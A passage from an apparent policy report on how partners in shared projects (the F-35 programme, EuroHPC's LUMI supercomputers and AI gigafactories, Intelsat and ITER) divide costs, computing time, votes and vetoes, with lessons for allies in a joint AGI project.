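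Drayson was judging a deal he had helped negotiate, and "operational sovereignty" could mean several things, but it did not mean that Britain could rewrite the aircraft's software. In 2009 Jon Schreiber, who ran the programme's international affairs, said that no partner, including Britain, would receive the source code needed to modify the software. The United States would develop and distribute the upgrades.

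So Britain probably obtained a strong promise of American cooperation, but not the ability to do without it. It still got more than a partner with less leverage could have expected, because it was the largest foreign contributor, its companies were important suppliers, and its departure would have encouraged others to leave. FlightGlobal thought other partners were unlikely to complain once Britain had signed.

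### Turkey's removal

Turkey joined the development phase in 2002 and paid its $175 million in cash. It signed the production memorandum in January 2007. Lockheed Martin's *Turkey Joins F-35 Program's Production and Sustainment Phase* (2007) announced that Turkish companies could compete for up to $10 billion of work over 30 years. President Erdoğan later said Turkey had paid a total of $1.4 billion into the programme.

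Turkish companies did well in the competition. *Turkey's F-35 Comeback Bid Still Hinges On Getting Rid Of Russian S-400s* (Newdick, 2026) puts their share of the programme's industrial work at an estimated 6 to 7 percent. They made more than 900 components, and their work included centre fuselages, landing gear and cockpit displays.

In June 2018, Turkey took delivery of its first F-35 at a ceremony in Texas. The aircraft stayed in the United States, where Turkish pilots were to train. The following year, Turkey received S-400 air defence missiles from Russia. The United States then removed Turkey from the programme, fearing that the S-400's radar would help Russia learn how to detect the F-35.

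Turkey had a seat on the steering board and had signed an agreement meant to last for decades, but neither gave it power over American exports. GAO had already noted in 2003 that the United States could, in the worst case, bar a partner from later phases if it refused to pay its fair share of cost increases. Turkey was instead excluded because of a purchase from another country.

Congress then put the exclusion into law through section 1245 of the defence authorisation act for 2020, which forbids the transfer of F-35s to Turkey while it possesses the S-400. That year's defence budget also set aside programme savings to convert Turkey's aircraft for the US Air Force and to find other manufacturers for parts made in Turkey, according to the Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF) Program* (2020).

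Turkey's factories gave it some hold-up power, but not enough to keep it in the programme. The Pentagon needed until about 2022 to phase out most Turkish production, but it could replace the suppliers. Turkish Aerospace Industries, for example, was the second source for the centre fuselage, so another company already made the same part. Russia was in a much stronger position on the space station because NASA had no comparable substitute for its vehicles.

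Turkey has since tried to rejoin the programme. In July 2026, President Trump said he would lift the sanctions the United States had imposed on Turkey in 2020 and might sell it F-35s, according to *US will lift sanctions on Turkey, possibly sell F-35 fighter jets* (Pamuk and Hayatsever, 2026). Turkey's defence minister, Yaşar Güler, visited the Pentagon on 30 November. His ministry wants the original 100 aircraft on the original terms, according to *Turkey Ready to Relinquish S-400 Ownership in Bid to Rejoin F-35 Programme* (The Levant Files, 2026).

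The next day Trump announced that Turkey had agreed to give up its S-400s and would get the fighters. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the United States would first have to verify that the missiles were gone. The State Department told Newdick that its position on Turkey's eligibility had not changed. The law also requires a certification to Congress and a waiting period before any transfer.

By 4 December nobody had named a country that would take the missiles, though reports had mentioned Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Satam (2026), in *Turkey Could Rejoin F-35 Program After Agreeing to Give Up S-400s*, reports that Greece's defence minister said his Saudi counterpart had denied any such plan. Even if Turkey gets its aircraft, it may not recover its factory work, because other companies now make the parts.

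### Dependence after delivery

The United States could keep Turkey's aircraft because they had never left American soil. An ally with F-35s in its own hangars is better protected, but politicians and commentators in Europe and Canada began to question the extent of that protection in early 2025, as relations between Washington and several allies worsened. Some suspected that the aircraft contained a "kill switch", a hidden way for the United States to disable it remotely. The F-35 Joint Program Office denied in March 2025 that any such switch exists, and nobody has publicly produced evidence of one.

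Even without a switch, the United States could ground the aircraft, though more slowly, so the denial did not settle the wider argument. An F-35 needs spare parts, software upgrades and mission data, the files that help its sensors recognise enemy radars and missiles. Under the production memorandum, a global organisation under the American-led programme office maintains the fleets, rather than each country maintaining its own. Lockheed Martin and the engine maker Pratt & Whitney are responsible for the services, and the user countries pay an annual fee.

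Some of this work takes place in Europe. Italy has an assembly plant at Cameri, and in 2017 the programme office assigned some engine maintenance to the Dutch air base at Woensdrecht. The base was also to house the European parts distribution centre. Such facilities would help in a dispute with Washington, but they would still need components and technical data from elsewhere in the network.

Supply problems already limit the F-35 fleet, even without hostile intent. In March 2023 the fleet could perform at least one of its missions only about 55 percent of the time, according to GAO's *F-35 Aircraft* (2023). More than 10,000 components were waiting for repair, and GAO attributed the poor performance partly to maintenance problems.

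Suppose an ally owns 40 working F-35s, the United States stops all support, and two more aircraft become unusable each month. The ally still has 28 after six months and 20 after ten. (The numbers are invented, and a well-stocked ally would last longer.) Owning the aircraft gives it time to fly missions that Washington opposes, look for other suppliers or negotiate. An ally with a tenth of the computing time at an American data centre would not have that time, because the operator could close its account the same afternoon. Owning F-35s still does not make an ally independent, and the remaining aircraft would become outdated if upgrades and new mission data stopped arriving.

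An ally that dislikes this dependence can buy fewer aircraft, as Canada has considered doing. Canada planned to buy 88 F-35s but began to reconsider in March 2025, after tensions with the United States. According to The Aviationist (2025), a minister said in October that Canada would take the 16 already in production, while a decision on the other 72 was pending. The Swedish company Saab offered its Gripen fighter as an alternative, with the prospect of 10,000 jobs in Canada.

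Industry Minister Mélanie Joly complained that the F-35 contract brought Canada too few jobs. Lockheed Martin replied that the industrial benefits would shrink if Canada cut its order, according to CJME, a Canadian radio station. In earlier testimony on openparliament.ca, a Canadian official said that Canada had received "virtually none" of the new industrial opportunities while it had made no commitment to buy. If Canada left the partnership, its companies would complete their existing contracts, but the work would then "peter out".

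## European supercomputers: computing time and votes in proportion to payment

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, or EuroHPC, closely resembles the shared data centre in the opening example. It buys supercomputers with money from the European Union and national governments. These funders then share the computing time. Its members include the Union (which the European Commission represents), all 27 EU countries, Iceland and Norway. A few other countries, such as Switzerland and Turkey, can join if they take part in the EU programmes that fund it.

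### How members divide the computing time

*Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021), which governs EuroHPC, gives the Union a share of the time on each machine in proportion to its share of the cost (Article 17). For the most powerful machines, this cost covers buying and running them, and the Union's share of the time cannot exceed half. For mid-range machines, the limit is 35 percent.

The remaining time goes to the host country, or to a hosting consortium, which is a group of countries that pay for the machine together. Their time should also reflect what they paid, but they agree on the exact division among themselves.

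In-kind contributions count as payment. The host can include what it spends on running the machine, such as the electricity bill, if an independent auditor certifies the costs. EuroHPC needs a figure in euros because both computing time and votes depend on it, whereas the space station's partners could trade modules for launches without agreeing on exact values.

Under the regulation, the Union keeps its percentage of the original machine after an upgrade. If the upgrade adds capacity, the Union gets additional time in proportion to what it pays towards the upgrade. Partners in the space station have no such claim on new capabilities.

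### How the governing board votes

The Commission and each participating state have one representative on EuroHPC's governing board. The board must try to reach consensus before it votes. The Union holds half of the votes and cannot split them. How the other half is divided depends on what the board is deciding.

| Decision | Division of the states' half of the votes | Majority required |
|---|---|---|
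| General administration, including access rules for the Union's share of time | Equal for all participating states | The Union plus at least half of the states' votes |
| Plans for buying machines, and the choice of sites | EU member states only | The Union plus 55% of those states, with 65% of their population |
| Inviting bids for a machine, choosing the supplier, and later selling or scrapping it | In proportion to each state's contribution to that machine | 75% of all votes |

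The Union can therefore block any of these decisions but cannot pass one alone. Norway has an equal vote on the access rules but no vote on where the machines go, because it is not an EU member. A country that paid nothing towards a machine can still vote on the rules for the Union's share of it, and the country's researchers may apply to use that share.

Decisions about a particular machine need 75 percent of all votes, including those of absent members, so staying away has the same effect as voting no. In-kind contributions count towards these votes only if an independent expert or auditor has certified them in advance. A member that fails to pay what it promised loses its votes until it pays, and the board can expel it.

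### LUMI: eleven countries and one machine

LUMI is a EuroHPC supercomputer in Kajaani, Finland. *European flagship supercomputer* (Ory, 2025) reports that LUMI cost over €202 million, half paid by the EU and half by a consortium that now has eleven countries. EuroHPC bought it under the 2018 regulation, which still governs it. CSC, a company owned by the Finnish state and Finnish higher education institutions, runs the machine.

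Half of LUMI's computing time belongs to EuroHPC, which allocates it by peer review to researchers across Europe. The consortium countries divide the other half according to their contributions, and each country chooses who uses its share. LUMI's *Resource allocation* describes the national shares as an extension of each country's own computing resources.

Sweden contributed about 3.5 percent of LUMI's funding and has a corresponding share of the machine, according to NAISS's *LUMI Sweden*. LUMI has 11,912 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. Running without interruption for a year, they would provide about 104 million GPU-hours. Sweden's share would be about 3.7 million, equivalent to having 417 of the chips to itself. Sweden does not own particular chips, however. Users from every country share the whole system and wait in the same queues.

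Small contributors joined because the computing was cheap. Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium, invested €3.5 million. The Flemish supercomputer centre, VSC, expected this to at least double the computing capacity available to Flanders for five years.

CSC physically controls LUMI but has limited authority to make decisions alone. Under the 2021 rules, the organisation that hosts a machine runs it from day to day, but must provide the quality of service set in its hosting agreement with EuroHPC. Each January it must submit an audit report and data on how much computing time users received. It can invite more countries into the consortium only if the Commission agrees. The host has some influence over the design, because EuroHPC must take into account the specifications in the host's application.

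The LUMI consortium also has its own strategic committee, on which each country has a representative. CSC's managing director has chaired the committee, which approved the Netherlands as the consortium's eleventh member.

### Norway's share of LUMI's successor

In August 2026, EuroHPC signed a contract for a second machine in Kajaani, LUMI-AI, which should begin operating in the second half of 2027. Six countries are contributing to the wider programme, which also includes a quantum computer and a service centre. Ory lists what each of them pays:

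| Contributor | Payment (€ million) | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 306.4 | 50.0% |
| Finland | 250.0 | 40.8% |
| Norway | 20.4 | 3.3% |
| Czechia | 11.0 | 1.8% |
| Denmark | 10.0 | 1.6% |
| Poland | 10.0 | 1.6% |
| Estonia | 5.0 | 0.8% |

Norway will receive just over 3 percent of LUMI-AI, according to Sigma2's *Norway joins LUMI-AI, Europe's new AI supercomputer* (2026). Sigma2, the company that represents Norway in the consortium, says this share exceeds the capacity of Norway's most powerful supercomputer.

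Norway's payment buys a proportional share of the computing time, but no formal power over the purchase if votes on LUMI-AI follow the percentages in the table. A decision needs 75 percent of the votes. The Union and Finland together have 90.8 percent, so they can pass one without the other countries. Either can also block one, because the remaining members have only 59.2 percent without Finland and 50 percent without the Union. The other five countries, including Norway, hold 9.2 percent between them, which is never enough to change the result.

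Norway could still persuade the others during the search for consensus, but Finland and the Union would know that they could win a vote without Norway.

A share in one machine also gives no right to a share in the next. Sweden, Belgium, Iceland, the Netherlands and Switzerland belong to the LUMI consortium but are not among the six countries paying for LUMI-AI. Sigma2 cites CSC's estimate that LUMI-AI will have ten times LUMI's capacity for AI. On that estimate, Norway's 3.3 percent of LUMI-AI would equal about a third of LUMI's entire AI capacity. Sweden will still have its 3.5 percent of LUMI, and its researchers can compete for time in the Union's half of LUMI-AI, but Sweden will have no reserved time on the new machine.

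### What the members do not vote on

The members vote on buying machines, where to put them, when to dispose of them and who can use the Union's share. The statutes give members no vote on what a user trains. On LUMI, peer reviewers or national bodies decide which projects receive time. If one of those projects produced a dangerous AI model, a country could not use its seat on the governing board to demand safety tests or stop the release of the weights.

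The access rules give the board some indirect influence. An open science policy requires most users of the Union's share to publish what they learn, though small and medium-sized companies are exempt when they work on their own innovations. Users can also lose time that they do not use. Following a EuroHPC decision, LUMI (2026) cuts a research project's total allocation to 60 percent of the original if the project has used 40 percent or less of it after six months. A project with a million GPU-hours that had used 300,000 would have 300,000 left instead of 700,000.

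The rules on military use show how little control a single state has. The 2021 regulation required the machines to "focus on civilian applications", but EuroHPC's executive director must grant the Union direct access if it asks for this for a purpose it considers essential to its security and defence. This exception, in the regulation's article on the Union's share of time, gives no individual state a veto. The Council removed the wording about civilian applications in January 2026.

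### Gigafactories: public money and private operators

The same amendment, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), provides for AI gigafactories, which are much larger data centres for developing and running very large AI models. Private companies can provide most of the money. The Council expects the next generation of leading models to need at least three to four times as many advanced AI chips as the most powerful existing EuroHPC sites have.

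The Union can pay up to 17 percent of the capital cost of the computing infrastructure, or promise to buy computing time of the same value. One or more participating states must contribute at least as much. A consortium, which can include private companies and chip suppliers, pays the rest of the investment and all the running costs. The Union and the states receive computing time in proportion to their share of the capital cost.

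Suppose the computing infrastructure costs €4 billion and running it costs another €2 billion over five years (both figures are invented). The Union and the host country each pay €680 million. Together they get 34 percent of the computing time, although their €1.36 billion is less than 23 percent of the total cost. The consortium gets the other 66 percent.

The consortium also manages the facility. A public body, made up of the Commission and the states that helped pay, must approve only certain decisions in advance:

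- agreements to give users from outside the EU access, if these might threaten the Union's security or strategic interests;
- major changes to the gigafactory's ownership, control or finances, including moving critical equipment out of the EU;
- a significant change in its strategic purpose.

The public funders can therefore stop a foreign takeover, but they would struggle to stop the consortium from using its own 66 percent to train a model the funders considered dangerous, unless they could show that this changed the facility's strategic purpose. The EU's AI Act might restrict the model, but it would do so whether or not a government had helped pay for the computers.

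Each gigafactory's hosting agreement could give the public funders more control. It must allow the Union "effective and proportionate scrutiny and control" to protect its strategic interests, and its negotiators will have to decide whether that covers training or releasing models.

The funders have more influence over models trained with public computing time. The Union can give free time to European projects that develop open frontier AI models, if they win a competition. These projects must make their models widely available to public authorities, researchers and businesses across Europe. An ally in a joint AGI project could similarly attach conditions to the computing time it contributes.

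### Courts that can enforce the shares

EU law makes EuroHPC's shares unusually secure. Every hosting agreement must give the Court of Justice of the European Union jurisdiction over disputes. If CSC withheld the Union's half of LUMI-AI's computing time, EuroHPC could sue. The Finnish parliament could not lawfully take that time away by statute, because EU law would override it. Turkey had no comparable protection when the US Congress barred it from receiving F-35s.

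The regulation requires this court clause in the agreement between EuroHPC and the host, but not in the separate agreement that divides the remaining time among the consortium countries. If Finland withheld Norway's 3.3 percent, Norway would therefore have to rely on whatever that separate agreement provides. Norway is also outside the EU, so it has no seat in the Council, which has amended EuroHPC's founding law twice since 2021.

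Even among EU members, hosts might keep their promises mainly because of their wider ties to the EU rather than because of the court. Finland receives EU funding and trades in the single market, and it would risk both by cutting off its partners. An ally contributing to an American data centre could copy EuroHPC's formula for dividing computing time, but it could not so easily copy the court or these ties. It would also need a quick remedy, because a judgment that restored its hours two years later would give it time on an older machine, after the lead state had already trained its next model.

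## Intelsat: votes in proportion to use

Intelsat built and ran the first worldwide system of communications satellites, which relayed telephone calls and television between continents. The United States founded it in 1964 with Western European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. As in EuroHPC, members voted in proportion to what they paid, but Intelsat based each member's payment on its expected use of the system. The allies had little control at first and gained much more in 1973.

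The United States could have built the system alone. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States wanted influence in developing countries and a quick victory over the Soviet Union in space. It also wanted to stop the telephone company AT&T from creating a private monopoly that served only rich countries.

Congress therefore set up a company, COMSAT, in 1962. Telephone and telegraph carriers owned half of its shares and the public owned the rest. The president appointed three of its 15 directors. COMSAT was both the American member of Intelsat and the manager of the whole system.

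### What members paid and received

The founders signed two interim agreements, which appear in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). The founders expected the system to cost $200 million, and each member paid a fixed percentage of the cost, called its quota. Britain's quota of 8.4 percent came to $16.8 million, Japan's 2 percent to $4 million and COMSAT's 61 percent to $122 million. The members owned the satellites jointly, in proportion to their quotas.

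A quota did not reserve any capacity. Members paid for the capacity they used, at a price that covered running costs, repayment of the investment and a return on it. The repayment and return went to the members according to their quotas. Suppose users paid $40 million in one year, $25 million of it for the investors (both figures are invented). If Britain accounted for 10 percent of the use, it would pay $4 million and get back $2.1 million, because its quota was 8.4 percent. Countries that did not invest could also lease channels, according to *International Governance, Organizational Standards, and the First Global Satellite Communication System* (Slotten, 2015).

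Members also received technical information. They and their companies could use inventions from Intelsat's contracts without paying royalties, but only to make equipment for Intelsat's own system, so a European company could not use them in a rival satellite. The right also did not cover rockets.

Unlike the space station's partners, Intelsat's members could not earn a larger share by supplying hardware. They paid in dollars or a currency convertible into dollars, and Intelsat bought satellites from companies that bid for the work. A French company that made satellite parts would be paid for them, but France would gain no votes. When bids were equally good, Intelsat was supposed to spread the contracts roughly in proportion to the quotas. By 1972 the United States supplied 52 percent of Intelsat's capital, but Intelsat spent 92 percent of its money there.

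### The voting arithmetic in 1964

Each member had one vote for each percentage point of its quota, and the quotas were based on forecasts of telephone traffic. This measure gave the United States its majority. Americans made the most international calls. Forethought notes that the negotiators also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, including those to places such as Hawaii and Puerto Rico. When American officials described their plans to the Soviet Union, the Soviet side asked why they gave so much weight to telephones and so little to television, according to the US State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Switzerland to the Department of State*.

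| Member | Votes |
|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 |
| Britain | 8.4 |
| France | 6.1 |
| West Germany | 6.1 |
| Italy | 2.2 |
| Switzerland | 2.0 |
| Ten other European members | 5.7 |
| Canada | 3.75 |
| Australia | 2.75 |
| Japan | 2.0 |

Later members could receive at most 17 percent combined, and every founder's quota would shrink proportionally to make room. The American share could therefore fall from 61 percent to 50.6 percent (61 × 0.83), but no lower. Forethought gives a starting share of 60.1 percent and a minimum of 50.5, but the annex to the agreement lists a starting share of 61.0.

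A committee of the larger members and groups of smaller ones governed the system. It had to seek unanimity first, but if that failed, it could decide most questions by a simple majority of votes cast. The United States could win such a vote alone, as long as members with another 8.5 votes attended.

Fourteen kinds of decision needed 12.5 votes more than the largest member held. They included the type of satellite, the budget, large contracts, launches, the price of capacity and COMSAT's fee for managing the system. In 1964 the United States had 61 votes and the other members had 39, so the threshold was 73.5. The United States could block any decision, but it needed allies' votes to pass one of these.

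If Canada, Australia and Japan voted with the United States, their combined 8.5 votes would still leave it four short of the number needed for an important decision. Britain, France or West Germany could supply the missing votes alone, and Italy and Switzerland could supply them together. The Europeans could therefore block such a decision only if they stayed almost united. Forethought writes that the United States had insisted on bringing Canada, Australia and Japan into the negotiations as a counterweight to Europe.

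For the first satellites, even a united Europe could not block the most urgent decisions for long. If the committee had not approved a budget item, contract or launch within 60 days, the threshold fell from 12.5 extra votes to 8.5. The same applied to choosing the type of satellite that would provide basic worldwide coverage. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 votes, so the United States could proceed without any European support, but only if all three agreed. If Japan refused, the United States would have to find two votes in Europe, and Switzerland alone had enough.

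The Europeans could therefore hold up a contract for two months and ask for something in return for agreeing sooner. This gave them leverage because the United States was in a hurry. The 60-day rule covered only the satellite planned for 1965 and the system for basic worldwide coverage, which the members hoped to complete in late 1967. It did not apply to later satellites, the price of capacity or the terms for new members, so the Europeans could block decisions on those for longer.

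But Europe's blocking power would weaken as more countries joined. If new members held 10 percent of the votes, Canada, Australia and Japan would have 7.65 votes between them, and the two groups together would exceed the 12.5 the United States needed. The Europeans would no longer be able to block decisions together once newcomers held about 4.4 percent. The Europeans could slow this down, because the newcomers' quotas and financial terms were among the fourteen kinds of important decision.

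According to Forethought, the committee made most of its decisions unanimously. Its members may have agreed, or some may have gone along because they could count the votes in advance and see who would win.

### COMSAT's two roles

COMSAT prepared the budgets, recommended which satellites to build and evaluated companies' bids, then cast 61 percent of the votes on its own proposals. The committee had to approve any contract above $500,000. COMSAT also had to give the other members' representatives the information they needed for their jobs, and technicians from member countries could help assess designs. These rules reduced COMSAT's information advantage, which Aghion and Tirole identify as a source of real authority, but COMSAT still decided what to propose.

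COMSAT was a private company, but the US government could try to direct its votes. In a memorandum held by the National Archives, an American official recommended instructing COMSAT to vote against a proposal on regional satellite systems.

### The promise to negotiate again

The Europeans accepted these terms because they had no satellites of their own to offer as an alternative. The US State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation* (1964) predicted that they would need many years to launch a competing system. It noted that American bargaining power "may well be at its peak" in the early years. It expected the Europeans to press for assurances about the permanent organisation, perhaps in exchange for letting COMSAT manage the interim one.

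The Europeans improved their position by bargaining together. COMSAT wanted to deal with each country separately, according to the March 1964 *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser (Chayes) to the Under Secretary of State*. The European governments replied that they were "determined to negotiate in common", and the United States sent a delegation to meet them. The Europeans also disliked an American proposal for the armed forces to share the system. Sweden and Austria reportedly said they could not join if half of the system was reserved for the US military. Armed forces eventually set up separate satellite systems, according to Forethought.

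The Europeans got their assurances in Article IX of the interim agreement. The committee had to recommend permanent arrangements by January 1969, and the United States then had three months to call a conference. The new arrangements had to protect existing investments and let every member help determine general policy. Members were supposed to aim for them to take effect by 1970.

But the article did not guarantee the allies a larger vote, and the interim terms would remain in force until new ones replaced them. If the conference had failed to agree, COMSAT would have kept its majority and its job as manager.

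### The settlement of 1973

The United States first proposed fairly small changes. According to the American briefing paper *INTELSAT Conference Issues*, the US proposals of October 1967 kept COMSAT as manager "at least for the present" and added a members' assembly with little power. Abbott Washburn, one of the American negotiators, told the COMSAT History Project that the central issue was whether to internationalise an organisation that had been "very much a creature of the United States".

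The conference opened in February 1969 and made slow progress until 1970, when Japan and Australia offered a compromise package. Both were among the three countries the United States had brought in as a counterweight to Europe. The delegates agreed on a text in May 1971, and it took effect in February 1973, three years late.

| | Interim agreement (1964) | Permanent agreement (1973) |
|---|---|---|
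| Basis for votes | Forecast telephone traffic | Measured use of the satellites |
| American share of votes | 61%, with a minimum of 50.6% | No more than 40% |
| Could the United States pass a decision alone? | Yes, on ordinary matters | No |
| Could it block one alone? | Yes | No |
| Manager | COMSAT | Intelsat's own staff, after a transition |

The permanent rules appear in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981). A Board of Governors with about 20 members replaced the committee. If the United States accounted for 52 percent of the use that counted towards votes, it would cast only 40 percent of the votes, and the other 19 governors would share the remaining 12 points equally, gaining about 0.63 points each. Small members would gain the most relative to their original share. A governor with 2 percent would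 rise to 2.63 percent, an increase of almost a third, while one with 10 percent would rise to 10.63 percent, an increase of about 6 percent.

If the board could not agree unanimously, a substantive decision needed the support of at least four governors who together held two-thirds of the votes. With 40 percent, the United States would need another 26.7 percent from at least three other governors. Its 40 percent would have been enough for a veto, since the others could not reach two-thirds without it, but a decision could also pass if all but three governors approved it, whatever their share of the votes. On a board of 20, any 17 governors could therefore overrule the United States, which needed three others on its side to block a decision.

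The agreement also created an Assembly of Parties, in which each country had one vote. The Assembly could confirm the choice of Intelsat's chief executive and approve the structure of the staff, but on general policy it could mostly only make recommendations. The board, where votes were in proportion to use, still made the decisions about satellites, budgets and contracts.

Members' investments now had to change with their use. *Statements of Committee III of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969) includes a proposal that, at the first adjustment, a member with a 3 percent quota and 4 percent of the use would buy another 1 percent. A country whose traffic grew could gain votes without asking the others to renegotiate, though it also had to invest more. By 1996, according to GAO, COMSAT's investment share had fallen to 19 percent, far too low for the 40 percent cap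 to matter.

COMSAT lost its management role more slowly than its votes. It received a six-year contract to keep providing technical and operational management until February 1979. At first, Intelsat's new secretary general could watch COMSAT negotiate major contracts but could not take part or supervise it. A director general with power over COMSAT had to take office by the end of 1976. The allies gained formal authority in 1973 but had to wait several years for a staff that worked for all the members.

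### Why the United States gave up its majority

The renegotiation clause gave the allies a conference and a deadline, but they could not use it to force the United States to accept the result. The permanent agreement needed approval from two-thirds of the members, who together held at least two-thirds of the quotas. The United States held more than half, so the agreement could not pass without its approval. The US delegation had wanted a higher threshold of 80 percent, according to *Comsat Memoranda, 1969* (1969).

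Membership had also grown, from the 19 founders listed in the interim agreement to the more than 60 countries that had accepted the permanent one by the day it took effect. The newcomers could hold at most 17 percent of the votes on the old committee, so they could not have outvoted the United States there. They probably had more influence at the conference, where the United States had to defend the dominance of one American company to all of them.

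American diplomatic aims were probably the most important cause. The United States wanted a single worldwide system, but it could connect a country only if that country built a ground station or let someone else build one. Canada and European countries were already asking for domestic or regional systems, and the Soviet Union was planning a rival called Intersputnik. An American paper in the National Archives argued that changing US policy on regional systems would make it easier for the Soviet Union to attract members. Refusing to share control of Intelsat would have given countries another reason to join or build a different system.

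The United States also had less to lose by then. It had used its early control to secure geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and worked with simpler ground stations. By 1969 Intelsat had reached every inhabited continent, in time to broadcast the moon landing. According to Forethought, American negotiators had expected from the start to give up later influence in exchange for speed and early control. Whalen likewise writes in *Aerosat, A Case Study of Failure* that it was clear by 1964 that COMSAT would not control the future of satellite communications.

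The allies thus avoided the obsolescing bargain, in which a contributor loses leverage once it has paid. The United States still needed their traffic, ground stations and commitment to a single system, and the clause set a date for them to use that leverage together. If the United States had no longer needed them, it could have attended the conference and kept the interim terms.

The United States also kept power outside the voting rules, because the Europeans still relied on American rockets to launch satellites for any separate system. The permanent agreement let members set up separate international systems after consulting the Assembly, whose findings would only be recommendations. But before the agreement took effect, the US State Department set out an interpretation under which a regional system would need the support of two-thirds of the Assembly. It acknowledged that this limited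 an earlier American promise to launch European satellites.

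## ITER: equal vetoes on the main decisions for unequal contributions

ITER is an experimental reactor under construction in southern France. It is meant to show that nuclear fusion, which releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, could become a practical source of power. The reactor is a tokamak, a ring-shaped vessel in which magnets will confine hydrogen at about 150 million degrees Celsius. ITER has seven members: the European Union (through Euratom, its atomic energy community), China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States.

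ITER's members contribute mostly hardware, as the space station's partners do, but none of them has NASA's power to decide when consensus fails. On the most important questions, a member that covers 9 percent of the construction cost has the same veto as Europe, which covers 45 percent.

### The bargain over the site

Europe and Japan both wanted to host the reactor, and by December 2003 their negotiations had reached a stand-off. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2006) describes how they ended it in June 2005. Europe got the site. In return, it promised to support a Japanese candidate for director-general, to let Japanese suppliers make, on Europe's behalf, components worth about 10 percent of the construction cost, and to accept more Japanese staff than Japan's contribution would justify. Europe and Japan also each agreed to contribute €339 million to joint fusion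 activities in Japan.

The members then divided the construction cost into eleven equal parts. Europe pays five (45.5 percent) and each of the other members pays one (9.1 percent), though all have equal access to the scientific results. Components and seconded staff make up more than 80 percent of the contributions. The negotiators gave each component a fixed value in a special unit based on 1989 dollars. A member that promised a magnet must therefore deliver it, and gets the same credit even if the magnet costs twice as much as expected.

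### Three classes of decision

A Council of the seven members supervises the project. Article 6 of the ITER Agreement, which the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006* reproduces, sets different rules for different decisions:

| Decision | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Choosing the director-general, setting the total budget, changing the cost shares, admitting new members, recommending amendments | Agreement of all seven members |
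| Most other matters, including the annual budget, senior staff and technical documents | Consensus if possible, otherwise a weighted vote |
| Matters of safety, licensing and environmental protection under the host country's law | The usual procedure, plus Europe's agreement |

The first row gives every member a veto. For example, the members foresaw that construction might cost about $358 million (in 1989 dollars) more than the original estimate, an increase of a tenth. They agreed to share this extra cost in the usual proportions, with Europe paying $163 million and India $32.5 million, but only if the Council approved it unanimously. India could therefore block the entire $358 million by refusing to pay its $32.5 million.

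India could not use the same veto to reduce its existing share of the cost, because that would also need every member's consent. Amendments are harder still to pass, because every member must ratify them under its own procedures after the Council recommends them unanimously. A national parliament may therefore be able to stop a change that its government supports.

The unanimity rule also led the partners to bargain over the director-general's job. Japan named the first director-general as consolation for losing the site, and the partners later let it name the second, Osamu Motojima, according to Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* (2014).

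### A vote on the annual budget

The Agreement states only that votes should reflect contributions. The voting weights appear in draft rules of procedure that the negotiators endorsed in April 2006 and the European Commission attached to its proposal. Both the weights and the cost shares change when the reactor begins operating.

| Member | Share of construction cost | Votes during construction | Share of operating cost | Votes during operation |
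|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 45.5% | 3 | 34% | 6 |
| Japan | 9.1% | 1 | 13% | 3 |
| United States | 9.1% | 1 | 13% | 3 |
| China, India, South Korea, Russia (each) | 9.1% | 1 | 10% | 2 |
| Votes needed to pass | | 6 of 9 | | 11 of 20, from at least four members |

Suppose that during construction the director-general proposes an annual budget that stays within the agreed total, and the members cannot reach consensus. Europe, Japan and India vote for it. They pay almost 64 percent of the construction cost but have only five votes, so the budget fails. If South Korea also votes for it, the budget passes with six votes, and the United States, China and Russia must accept it.

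Europe cannot block this budget alone, because the other six members have exactly the six votes needed to pass it. If one of them sided with Europe, the remaining five votes would not be enough. Europe pays five times as much as India for three times as many votes. The European Commission said the system respects contributions "without giving a predominant position to a single Member".

During operation, the three largest contributors will have 12 votes, one more than the 11 required for a decision, but they will still need the support of a fourth member. Europe will need at least two allies to block a decision. If only Japan sided with it, the other five members would have exactly 11 votes, enough to pass the decision.

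So a member that can be outvoted on annual spending can still veto an increase in the total. The director-general could get several annual budgets approved over India's opposition, but would need India's consent to spend beyond the agreed limit.

### Control through components

The members also control much of the work. Each has a domestic agency that procures the components the member promised. The negotiators divided the reactor into about 90 packages of work and assigned them to the members. The United States took the central solenoid, a large magnet in the middle of the ring, and India took the cryostat, the vessel that surrounds the machine.

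Other packages went to several members at once because all of them wanted experience that might help their companies in a future fusion industry, according to the journal Science (2014). Six members make superconducting cable for the magnets, for example. Europe was to build seven of the nine sectors of the vacuum vessel, the ring that will contain the fusion reactions, and South Korea was to build the other two.

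The central ITER Organization designs the reactor and must assemble it. For a typical component, it agrees on the specifications with a domestic agency, which then chooses a company and signs the contract. The central staff can take part in the choice and monitor the work, but the agency is the company's customer. In *Nuclear physics pull together for fusion* (2015), Bigot, then the organization's director-general, stresses that the agencies are legally and administratively independent of it.

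The negotiators planned for agencies that failed to deliver. If such an agency and the director-general cannot agree on a recovery plan, the agency must give the central organization enough money to buy the component itself. But a new supplier needs time to learn to make a part that may have no equivalent anywhere, and other work may have to wait for it. Late contracts for tools, for example, left one of ITER's largest buildings idle for years after its completion in December 2011. Each agency therefore has some power to hold up the project, whether or not it means to use it. The Council also cannot move a package to another member without the consent of the members concerned, even though it otherwise decides such matters by weighted vote.

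Fixed values made design changes especially hard to settle. Suppose advances in physics require a thicker component. The agency making it will spend more but earn no extra credit, so it asks the central organization for compensation, which all seven members would have to fund. The other members may reply that the change is unnecessary. In *New ITER head is confident the fusion energy project will succeed* (Physics Today, 2015), Robert Iotti, an American who then chaired the Council, said such disagreements could lead to "interminable discussions" lasting months.

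European and Korean manufacturers made sectors of the vacuum vessel using different techniques and tolerances, but the central organization had to fit them together. Every change to one part affected others, and the resulting exchanges between the organization, the members and the suppliers had cost tens of millions of euros by 2015, according to Bigot.

### The 2013 management assessment

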